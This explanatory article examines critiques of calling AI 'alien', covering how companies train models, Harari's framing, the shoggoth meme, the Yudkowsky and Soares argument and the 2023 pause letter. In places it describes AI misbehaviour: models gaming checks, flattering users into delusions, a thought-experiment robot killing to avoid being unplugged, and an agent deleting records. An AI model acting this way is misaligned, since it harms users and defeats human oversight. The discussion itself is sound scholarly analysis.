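# The criticism that calling AI "alien" hides the companies and people who make it

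## What calling AI alien means, and what critics say it hides

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and several researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have described advanced AI as an alien mind or intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist has done so since September 2026. Critics, many of them scholars of AI ethics, object that companies make these systems from other people's writing and labour, and that the word "alien" hides both the companies and those people.

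### Origin, workings and goals

Calling AI "alien" can mean that it came from somewhere else, that it works unlike a human mind, or that it pursues goals foreign to ours. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an argument against one does not refute the others.

Almost nobody who calls AI "alien" claims that it came from somewhere else. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), spends much of his essay *An Alien Mind* on how the company trains its models. Critics worry about what the word suggests. In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) think the adjective "artificial" already calls up caricatures of "alien minds" that reproduce themselves inside computers, a picture that leaves out firms and workers. Their essay is a manifesto and doesn't test what readers take from the word.

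The claim about AI's workings has better support, some of it from the critics. Campolo and Crawford (2020) point out in *Enchanted Determinism* that a network may recognise faces without using eyes, noses or mouths. Changes to a photograph that no one can see can also make an image classifier label a panda a gibbon with high confidence. Pasquinelli and Joler accept that no theory yet explains why neural networks succeed and fail as they do, and compare this to the steam engine, which ran before anyone had worked out thermodynamics. The linguist Emily Bender concedes less. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls talk of mysterious capabilities "quite suspect", arguing that people should be able to understand what they build and that claims about capabilities extrapolate from a limited set of tests. It is fair to ask for better evidence of capabilities, but the steam engine shows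 that people can build something without understanding it.

On goals, Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. This claim matters most to researchers who fear losing control of AI. Critics reply that people choose the goals. Whether they do depends on the details of training.

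### How a company makes a model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function that uses billions of adjustable numbers to turn input text into output text. Making one takes roughly five steps.

Staff at the company first decide what data to collect. In its summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, the largest category on the form. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, synthetic data and human-generated text. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes "a proprietary mix" of similar data. Writers, programmers and others did the work of producing the text. According to Bender, the companies behind the models of the early 2020s took much of their training text from the open internet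 and from libraries of pirated books, without paying.

In pretraining, which comes next, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. If it gave the token that actually followed a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a token it rated at 50 per cent and about 4.6 for one at 1 per cent. An algorithm shifts all the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this across the collection. Engineers choose the size of the network, the mix of text and the amount of computing power. These choices affect the network's behaviour as well as its skill. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the system's improvements in alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals and values its makers intend) start with the composition of the pretraining data. Nobody sets the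 individual numbers by hand, though, which is why Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed".

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. To change that, companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to score answers by those preferences, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that score highly. The company decides what the raters should look for, and Bender notes that the raters may be paid data workers or ordinary users of the product. AI now does much of this kind of grading. Pachocki describes AI graders that check a model's actions against a "spec" or "constitution", which people write. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes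 how the company intends its model Claude to behave and what values it intends Claude to have. A shorter 2023 version drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

The next step is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program tests each result (for example, whether a proof holds or code runs), and training makes the steps behind successful attempts more likely. The company picks the tasks. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics by focusing on it more, but puts automated AI research first. Specialists supply some of the training material. Bender cites the start-up Mercor, which connects AI labs with doctors, lawyers, physicists and software engineers for gig work and reached a valuation of $10 billion in late 2025. Still, human work shapes the finished behaviour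 less directly at this step than at any other. Training rewards a successful result however the model reached it, so the model can end up with methods that no person wrote down or demonstrated. This gives defenders of the word "alien" more evidence than pretraining does.

Finally the company releases the model, often as an agent, which has tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person directing each one. Someone must decide which tools it gets, who can use it, and what safeguards it has. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same trained network. The company restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software, and offers Fable 5 to everyone with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Customers then choose what to ask of an agent, and often step in themselves. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figures for agents in its own research. More than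 half of the successful tasks that took the agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the post that gave these figures, OpenAI also said that its people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

So at every step a company makes choices it could have made differently, and the model never arrives from elsewhere. But choosing a training process gives a company less control than choosing the result would. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the company. A company can still be fully answerable for a system whose goals it has failed to determine.

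### The four charges

Critics bring four charges against the language of alien and autonomous AI. The sentences in this table are invented, as is the company Acme.

| Charge | A sentence of the kind critics object to | A rewrite that names the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mystification | "A new kind of mind has emerged, and nobody knows how it thinks." | "Acme trained a model on trillions of words and cannot yet explain many of its answers." |
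| Shifted responsibility | "The agent went rogue and deleted the customer's records." | "Acme sold an agent with permission to delete records, and it deleted a customer's." |
| Hidden labour and data | "The AI taught itself to spot abuse." | "Acme paid contractors to label abusive messages and trained a model on their labels." |
| Hype | "Superhuman intelligence will soon transform every office." | "Acme, which sells office software, predicts that its next model will do most office work." |

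Critics use "mystification" to mean making a manufactured system look like a mysterious being. The rewrite in the first row keeps the admission of ignorance about the system but adds who owns it.

Bender borrows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's list of reasons why it is hard to trace who is accountable for software: many people work on it, licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is the nearest thing to blame. Bender also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to an accident, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, takes the blame rather than the machine, and so protects the organisation that built the system.

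The charge of hidden labour covers both people whom companies pay and people whom they do not. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) includes among the obscured humans the "sweatshop workers" who guide language models and members of the public whose data companies take without their knowledge. Bender cites a 2020 estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that data work makes up about 80 per cent of the effort in a machine-learning product. The estimate predates the current generation of models, so it is a poor guide to how much of the effort behind them is data work.

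*Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that hype lets makers claim to have created something of great power over which they have "no responsibility or control". Companies' marketing does not always fit that description. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch announcement, boasting of control as well as power.

### A short history of the criticism

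The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) attributed public fear of AI partly to confusion about the word "autonomy". Engineers call a program autonomous when its course of action depends on conditions while it runs, without human intervention. In the paper's example, a share-trading program breaks a tie between two companies with a random number instead of asking its user. Laypeople take the word to mean that the program has free will and interests of its own.

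The other problem they identified was "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see all the people and decisions that go into an AI system. They applied it to a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it because nothing in its goal counts against murder. They asked who had given a chess robot a weapon and the software to use it. They argued that releasing a robot that can harm people "is a human act", and that those who release it are responsible for the consequences.

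Johnson and Verdicchio were reassured by the limits that a program and its hardware set, but that part of their argument has aged badly. They observed that Microsoft's Twitter bot picked up racial slurs but did not learn to use internet banking. OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra for computer use, browsing and cybersecurity, so the limits on such a system allow much of what a person can do at a keyboard. Johnson and Verdicchio's point about release does not depend on those limits, and if anything it matters more when a company releases a general-purpose tool.

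Campolo and Crawford coined the name "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as magical and beyond present science, and also as able to read people's identities, emotions and character from data. One of their examples is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, who compared the program AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien. The sociologist Max Weber had described modern life as disenchanted, meaning that people believe they could in principle master anything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation, yet its own experts kept calling it magic. Campolo and Crawford argued that such talk puts these systems "outside of regulation, outside of responsibility".

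Their most telling case is a 2018 study by two Stanford researchers. Its title announced that deep neural networks beat people at telling sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The system was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. The photographs and stated orientations came from users of a dating site. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, cleaned the data, and others served as the human judges. The title credited the network, and the accuracy figures drew attention away from why anyone should sort faces this way.

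AlphaZero is a harder case for the critics. Campolo and Crawford trace the insights of deep learning to patterns in vast amounts of data from everyday life, but they also say that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The critics can still point to the DeepMind staff who chose the game, the method and the computers, but they cannot say that the program's strategies came from human games.

In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) later built on enchanted determinism to argue that people use claims of magic strategically to escape legal or moral responsibility. Campolo and Crawford were more careful about motive. They found magical language among critics and independent experts as well as sellers, and argued that it has its effects whether or not anyone intends them.

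Pasquinelli and Joler, also writing in 2020, rejected what they called "legends of alien cognition" and described machine learning as an instrument like the telescope, for seeing patterns in more data than a person could survey. They separated the black box effect, the real difficulty of following a deep network's reasoning, from black box rhetoric, the portrayal of AI as an occult power that nobody can study or govern. They argued that talk of autonomous machines hides workers and the growing independence of technology companies. Their main example was ImageNet, the image collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, which anonymous workers around the world labeled for a few cents per task. The telescope comparison suits an image classifier well but an agent less well, because a telescope does not act on what it shows.

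Bender's article, which appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and in an Oxford encyclopedia that June, criticizes the term "artificial intelligence" itself. John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal, and in Bender's reading it was a marketing term from the start. People have since applied it to protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation, face matching and chatbots. Bender argues that using one name for these separate, purpose-built systems creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. If that is right, there is no single thing for "alien intelligence" to describe. The argument works for the list as a whole, since a face matcher gains no understanding from sharing a label with a chatbot, but it doesn't work for the newest individual language models. One model, GPT-6 Astra, now writes software, operates a computer and scores 98 per cent on the hardest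 tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so some of the flexibility that Bender attributes to the label belongs to the model itself.

### Alien framing, anthropomorphism and autonomy language

Much of this criticism is aimed at language that never calls AI alien. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties to non-human entities. Whether an artificial system could have a substantially non-human mind is, for them, a separate and open question. People who call AI alien assume that it could, and deny that it is like us. The term can even be used to warn users against anthropomorphizing a chatbot. But calling AI alien still attributes a mind to it, so Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Freire and colleagues cite, counts "alien intelligence" among the misleading metaphors,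 along with "AI thinks".

Autonomy language makes the AI system the doer, as in "the agent went rogue", and it need not imply any kind of mind. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) criticised a friendly version of it. Sarkar argued that an ordinary tool involves the work of a toolmaker and a user, but AI also involves the work of data labellers, and calling the software a collaborator gives it credit for their work. This is the same charge of hidden labour, but its target is a word that makes AI sound familiar rather than alien. One of Bender's examples of shifted accountability also involves a familiar role. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders.

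The categories can also be hard to tell apart within a single dispute. Johnson and Verdicchio accused Omohundro of making a chess robot too human by giving it a person's drive to protect itself. But Omohundro argued that the robot resists being unplugged because it could then no longer play chess, and that it lacks the human scruples that would stop a person.

Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which presenting AI systems as agents or as instruments influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. That finding is about autonomy language, so it does not show how the word "alien" affects blame.

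## Harari's "alien intelligence" and the shoggoth cartoon

The historian Yuval Noah Harari wants people to read "AI" as "alien intelligence". Many AI researchers know the same idea from a cartoon of a tentacled monster in a smiley mask. Harari uses "alien" to argue for caution, and the cartoon started as a joke among people who follow AI research, so neither began as company marketing.

### Harari's proposal

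Harari objects to "artificial" because it suggests an artefact that people designed and therefore control. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he proposes "alien" instead because AI depends less on human designs as it develops. He has defended the choice in interviews, including one with the podcaster Rich Roll, transcribed by The Singju Post. He does not use the word to imply that AI is conscious, and in a sentence from *Nexus* that appears in Blockworks' *Yuval Noah Harari on alien intelligence and the end of human history*, he calls it "non-conscious but very powerful".

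Harari's premise is that AI is the first tool in history that makes decisions by itself. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told a London audience that atom bombs could decide nothing, and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (2025), a talk in Beijing, Harari used a coffee machine to explain what he means by deciding. A machine that makes an espresso when someone presses a button is just automatic. It becomes an AI if it has watched a customer for weeks, predicts that the customer wants an espresso and makes one unasked. It is "really an AI" if it then invents a new drink. On this definition, an AI learns and changes by itself, and Harari concludes that it is unpredictable and untrustworthy no matter how its makers designed it.

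Harari's coffee machine illustrates the critics' complaint well. In his story, the machine tells the customer that it has been monitoring them. A real one would have a manufacturer that fitted the sensors, kept the data and let the machine pour drinks nobody had ordered. It would decide "by itself" only in the engineers' sense described by Johnson and Verdicchio, meaning that no person picks the particular action. Their share-trading program did that too, so AI is probably not the first such tool. Newer systems differ in how many situations they can handle and how little their makers can foresee of the results.

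Harari also includes "changing by itself" in his definition of AI, then uses it to argue that no design can keep an AI safe. But companies normally stop changing a language model's parameters before they release it, and they decide whether to train it further. A chatbot that has "learned" a customer's habits is mostly relying on stored notes. This objection to Harari would be weaker if AI systems came to train their successors with little human direction.

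Harari's speeches obscure the companies that make AI in some parts and point to them in others. He compares AI to spaceships full of intelligent aliens that will land by 2030, and no government could regulate the maker of such ships. Yet he also says that this invasion is coming from California. He says that when he asks the people who lead AI development why they move so fast, almost all of them answer that they cannot trust their competitors to slow down. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, the same people say yes. In London he proposed taxing large investments in AI to pay for regulation, forbidding AI to pass as human, and treating the decision to deploy a system as separate from the decision to develop it. These measures would bind companies, but an audience may well remember the spaceship comparison better than the proposals.

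### The monster and the mask

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a story H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. They are shapeless masses of protoplasm that grow eyes and limbs to suit the task. Even in the story, they are a manufactured product. An extraterrestrial race called the Elder Things made them as slaves, and they rebelled.

Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), traced the comparison between AI and shoggoths through 1,271 posts on X, formerly Twitter. They date it to 2015, when a Google image network's picture of a slug-like animal covered in eyes leaked onto Reddit and an anonymous user asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. The word then referred to what AI produced. According to *Meme in AI*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, the drawing that applied it to the model itself appeared on 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT.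 A user called Tetraspace had drawn two nearly identical monsters in Microsoft Paint. One was labelled "GPT-3", after OpenAI's 2020 language model. The other wore a small smiling mask and was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF".

Tetraspace was replying to a post that said people could not accept the truth about GPT-3, that it "is a mirror", and had modified it to make it understandable. The monster therefore began as a picture of humanity as reflected in its collected writing. In January 2023 another user gave the masked monster a speech bubble claiming that it only exhibited behaviours its creators had engineered. Goujon and Ricci read this as a way of blaming OpenAI for faults that people were attributing to ChatGPT.

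The best-known version, from February 2023, is a diagram of training. The monster's body stands for pretraining. A pinkish human face growing out of it stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a smaller set of worked examples. A yellow smiley in front of the face stands for RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used the picture to explain the three stages in a series of posts that drew nearly 700,000 views. When the journalist Kevin Roose noticed a shoggoth sticker on an AI executive's laptop, the executive called it "the most important meme in A.I.", according to a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) recounts that a test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose it wanted to be free and alive, and that a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing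 the shoggoth".

The cartoon implies that politeness is a small addition to something much larger and stranger. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert asks whether the later training conceals a stable agent that was there all along, selects one of many characters the model can play, or constructs a default character in a system that has no single self. The cartoon, as most people read it, assumes the hidden agent. On the forum LessWrong, one writer asked whether the model might be masks all the way down, and the essayist Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be doing the acting. Gwern is right that something underneath does the computing, but that doesn't show that it wants anything. Anthropic's "persona selection model" of February 2026 seems closer to the second possibility, that training selects a character.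 In the blogger chipx86's summary, talking to an AI is like talking to a character in a story that the AI is telling.

The labelled cartoon shows the stages of training but not the company that runs them or the people who supply the ratings. It also borrows the shoggoth from Lovecraft without the Elder Things, who created the shoggoths as slaves.

### What a human-sounding surface can prove

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most developed case for taking the shoggoth seriously. They start from the fact that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately, whether or not the model resembles the people who wrote the text.

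Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the row "8633, 89, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and must factor it to be sure of what follows. With large primes, factoring becomes practically impossible, though multiplying is still easy. Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper well, a model would need to know more about the world than the author knew before running the experiment. Training therefore rewards a different skill from the one people used to write the text, and that skill isn't limited to their level.

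Matching outputs also don't imply matching methods. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a LessWrong post from 2023, points out that a programmer can work out in their head what a short Python program will print, while a computer gets the same answer by executing machine instructions one at a time. The same applies to character, since an actor can imitate every drunk in a pub without being drunk.

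The bearing on goals is easiest to see as a matter of odds. Friendly text should change one's opinion by the following factor:

odds of human-like goals after reading = odds before × P(friendly text, given human-like goals) / P(friendly text, given other goals)

A company trains its chatbot until it produces friendly text. If that training would succeed whether or not the chatbot's goals are alien, the probability of friendly text is close to 1 in both cases, so seeing such text hardly changes the odds that the goals are alien. This is a strong argument, but it leaves the goals unknown and doesn't show that they are alien.

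Yudkowsky and Soares support the further step with an analogy to evolution. Soares used it when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why helpful chatbots should not give hope. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced creatures that like sweet things and sex, and that now eat calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Training for helpfulness might likewise produce drives that lead to helpful behaviour during training and to something else once the system has more options.

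In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *If AIs are trained on human data*, they grant that such training makes an AI more likely to care about the things people care about, "but this doesn't help much". A million monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare, but they will still produce neither. A model trained on human writing has some representation of kindness, but they argue that caring about kindness in the way people mean it is a narrow target.

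The argument has at least two weak points. Behaviour barely changes the odds only when training selected for it, so conduct in situations that nobody trained for is better evidence, and a sceptic should say what conduct would count in the model's favour. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their reply to the book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it among critiques, next to an essay in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like safe motivations need to be. Carlsmith's question matters because the target is narrow only if the AI must want exactly what people want. An AI that reliably declined to seize power could have odd tastes and still be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute whether anyone can train that refusal so that it holds under new conditions.

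### Parrots, markets and mirrors

The critics who answer this disagree about what a language model is. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, describes it as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, because people habitually assume that somebody meant something by a fluent text. Much of the paper covers other matters, such as the energy used in training and datasets too large to document. Gebru's employment at Google ended in a dispute over the paper.

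The parrot and the shoggoth both start from the observation that fluent text does not show there is a human-like mind behind it. Bender and her colleagues concluded that there was no mind there, while Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that nobody knows what is there. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the first conclusion. He argues that knowing how a system learns does not tell us what it has learned, since brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input and nobody infers from this that people merely predict.

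The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi instead accept the shoggoth comparison. Shalizi (2023), in *On Shoggothim*, calls it right because a language model condenses a vast and chaotic body of human writing into something usable. But they object that older shoggoths already exist, such as markets and bureaucracies. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. A car maker need not know how to mine lithium, because the price of a battery summarises that knowledge. Bureaucratic categories and elections also compress what millions of people know and want. People who lose a job or fall into the wrong category find these systems inhuman, though they consist entirely of human activity. Farrell argues that neither markets nor models are intelligent or capable of choice, and that machine learning will not rise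 up "any more (or any less)" than markets and bureaucracies already have.

This shows that something can be made entirely of human parts and still be alien to every individual human. The comparison is less successful as reassurance, because a bureaucracy needs clerks, who can refuse an order, leak it or go on strike, whereas AI agents might do the same work without them. It also has a drawback for the critics, because nobody owns the market system the way OpenAI owns GPT-6 Astra. A reader who thinks of a model as a new kind of market may lose sight of the company just as easily as one who thinks of it as a monster.

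In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem by discussing ownership directly. They group large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, as ways to use information that other people have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. They expect the usual conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it to be worse because a few companies own the models. They think talk of superintelligent agents distracts from this.

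They also argued that models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power would not change that. This claim has held up poorly. OpenAI's agents now finish research tasks that last several hours, though people often step in. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) still describes models as "jury-rigged" to produce text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which hardly fits systems that have proved new theorems. The paper is more convincing about whom users are dealing with. Farrell and Shalizi argue that a model gives its users the illusion of interacting with just a machine rather than "an assemblage of people", and that someone with the right access can trace an output back to the source texts that shaped it. The company that trained the model controls that access.

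In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor prefers to compare AI to a mirror. She argues that it reflects humanity's recorded past, including the distortions in what people happened to record, and that a reflection is not a second mind. She worries that people will treat the reflection as an authority and let it reproduce old patterns instead of exercising new judgement. The post that prompted the first shoggoth drawing used the same metaphor to nearly opposite effect, since its author thought the reflection was monstrous and wanted the mask removed. The mirror is also a poor model of an AI agent that uses tools to do a day's work, because a mirror does nothing when nobody stands in front of it.

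Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, rejects the word "alien" but accepts almost everything that Vallor and Farrell deny. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) he treats prediction as the core of intelligence in both brains and machines, and AI as a continuation of humanity's collective intelligence. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of the book, suggests that even Portia spiders, which solve problems slowly in many small steps, use something like a language model's chain of thought. On this view AI is part of humanity, and a contest between "us" and "them" makes little sense. But calling AI "part of humanity" can hide its owners as well as "alien" does, because the companies that own the models set the prices and decide what the models may refuse.

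### What human data settles

Almost nobody makes the claim that human training data disproves, which is that AI has a non-human origin. Anthropic, a leading AI company, affirms Claude's human origin in its constitution for Claude while also presenting it as a new kind of entity and acknowledging what is non-human and strange about it. The document describes Claude as created by humans and deeply shaped by the record of human civilisation, and expresses the hope that Claude need not feel like an outsider to that civilisation or see humans and AIs as opposing camps. However, Anthropic uses the document in training, so if Claude describes itself in these terms, that is partly a result of the document and cannot confirm that the description is correct.

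Whether language models work like human minds is less settled. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* asks the reader to imagine that aliens train a model of the same design on their own internet, and whether it would think like the aliens or like our models. If it would work much as ours do, then a model's workings come from its design and training method, and training on human text does not make them human. The post leaves the question open. A commenter who thought the evidence pointed the other way cited some twenty studies that compare language models with recordings of brain activity. Several report that a model's internal states help predict activity in the brain's language areas. The post's author replied that this shows a likeness to the parts of the brain that process language, not to human thought as a whole. Another participant settled on "somewhat alien, not highly alien".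 That seems a fair reading of the evidence they had, though it covered only models from 2023 and earlier.

Human data also makes some goals more likely than others, without determining them. It supplies the concepts, and later training determines what the system does with them. As an example of strange drives, Yudkowsky and Soares say that chatbots seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. A more ordinary explanation for at least some of this is that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a company that trains on human approval can expect flattery, even of delusions. If that is the cause, the behaviour is unintended and harmful, but it comes from human preferences and a commercial choice of what to reward. It would still support their broader claim that companies do not reliably get the goals they train for.

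### Training on results

Harari's best evidence for calling AI "alien" is AlphaGo, the program made by Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Harari says it used strategies that had not occurred to players in thousands of years. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in some 30 million positions from games between people, and then had it play against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee, its 37th move looked like a mistake to professional commentators. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo had put the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. That estimate drew on its training on human games, while playing against itself had taught it when to choose a move that people rarely would.

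Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks brings the same combination to language models. This is strong evidence against the claim that a model only recombines human writing, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone has written. Lambert observes that the shoggoth is in many ways a stronger meme than ever, less because of RLHF than because people understand so little about these models, especially as companies scale up reinforcement learning.

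The human writing still matters because training can only strengthen successes that occur. If a pretrained model solves a problem with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give about a 63 per cent chance. If *q* is zero, no number of attempts will help, and a network that had never read any mathematics would be in that position for most hard problems. Human writing therefore largely determines where the search begins, and the company chooses the problems and how the answers are checked. The critics can still claim that human work makes the system possible, but they have to give up the stronger claim that everything it does was already in the text.

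This supports the case for alien methods more than the case for alien goals. A new proof may surprise every mathematician without showing whether the system that found it wants anything. The concern about goals arises because the same training rewards passing the check, and a model can sometimes pass without doing what the check's author intended.

### The charge of mystification

*Sense of sentience* (Bryson, 2025) states the charge most plainly. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, was replying to people who believe their chatbot has become sentient, a few of whom write to her almost every week. She explains that a corporation trains a model on data it has taken or bought, pays people to make the result polite, and then keeps data on each user and adjusts the output to suit them. She describes the user's "my AI" as a small corporate interface to "a giant library of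 human culture", shared with millions of others. She argues that mystifying AI makes people give up some of their agency to a company while believing they have met someone.

The criticism is also political. In an earlier post, Bryson faulted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for treating a future AI as a single "other", like a mother with power over a child. She argued that if anyone were foolish enough to let an artificial entity act without oversight, it would be more like a city or a corporation, which people have governed for millennia. Farrell and Shalizi likewise complain of the "mythic garb" that obscures what AI does to existing institutions. Seeing AI as an institution rather than a superior being leads people to ask who runs it and who pays, instead of how to appease or defeat it.

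Some uses of "alien" fit this criticism exactly. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2024) advises users to think of AI as "an alien person rather than a human-built machine". He makes clear that this is a metaphor and that current systems have no consciousness or feelings. The advice may be practical, since habits from ordinary software mislead people about chatbots. But following it means setting aside the fact that humans built AI, which is what the critics want people to keep in mind.

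The criticism applies less well to the shoggoth cartoon. Bryson's correspondents feel close to something that seems to know them, rather than awed by something foreign, so a picture of a friendly mask on an unfamiliar machine would be a useful warning to them. Goujon and Ricci found that people used the cartoon to teach the stages of training and to signal, including with mugs and soft toys, that they belonged to a community. The critics don't test in their essays whether the word "alien" makes readers forget the company, so that part of their criticism remains a plausible guess.

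The mystery is also partly real. Farrell himself describes what happens inside these models as effectively incomprehensible at present. This worries him because a citizen can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision, but tracing why a model gave a particular answer is far harder. Speakers mystify AI when they treat not knowing how a system works as if it meant not knowing who is responsible for it.

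For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions, even about the weather, with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ethan Zuckerman's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (Prospect, 2025) reports the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's explanation that someone had added the claim to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every user's question. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Tufekci's evidence came partly from Grok's own account of its instructions, which Zuckerman notes could have been false. He sympathises with the view that AI is not magic, but thinks the episode shows how abnormal these systems are, because programmers of his generation could count on a computer to follow its instructions logically. In this case a person with access to xAI's product wrote the instruction,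 and looking for an alien behind the mask would not have helped to identify them.

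## The 2023 pause letter and the reply of the Stochastic Parrots authors

In March 2023 Harari, Nate Soares and Steve Omohundro signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds" and cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support. Nine days later the paper's four authors replied that talk of such minds draws attention away from harms that companies already cause. Critics have repeated this argument since, and researchers have tested part of it.

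### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the main developers did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), AI research in general could continue and existing products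 could stay on the market.

The letter's case for a pause rested on four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? Elsewhere the institute wrote of "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. Both descriptions present AI as alien without using the word. The third question does acknowledge that someone develops these minds, but its "we" attributes a decision made by a few companies to all of humanity. The institute partly corrects this after the fourth question by insisting that nobody should delegate such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

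By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that some early signatures were fake, such as one for China's president, Xi Jinping. It also noted that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

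### The reply

The institute had listed the Stochastic Parrots paper first among the research it cited as evidence that "human-competitive" AI poses profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned of nearly the opposite problem with language models, that people mistake fluent text for the work of a mind. Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

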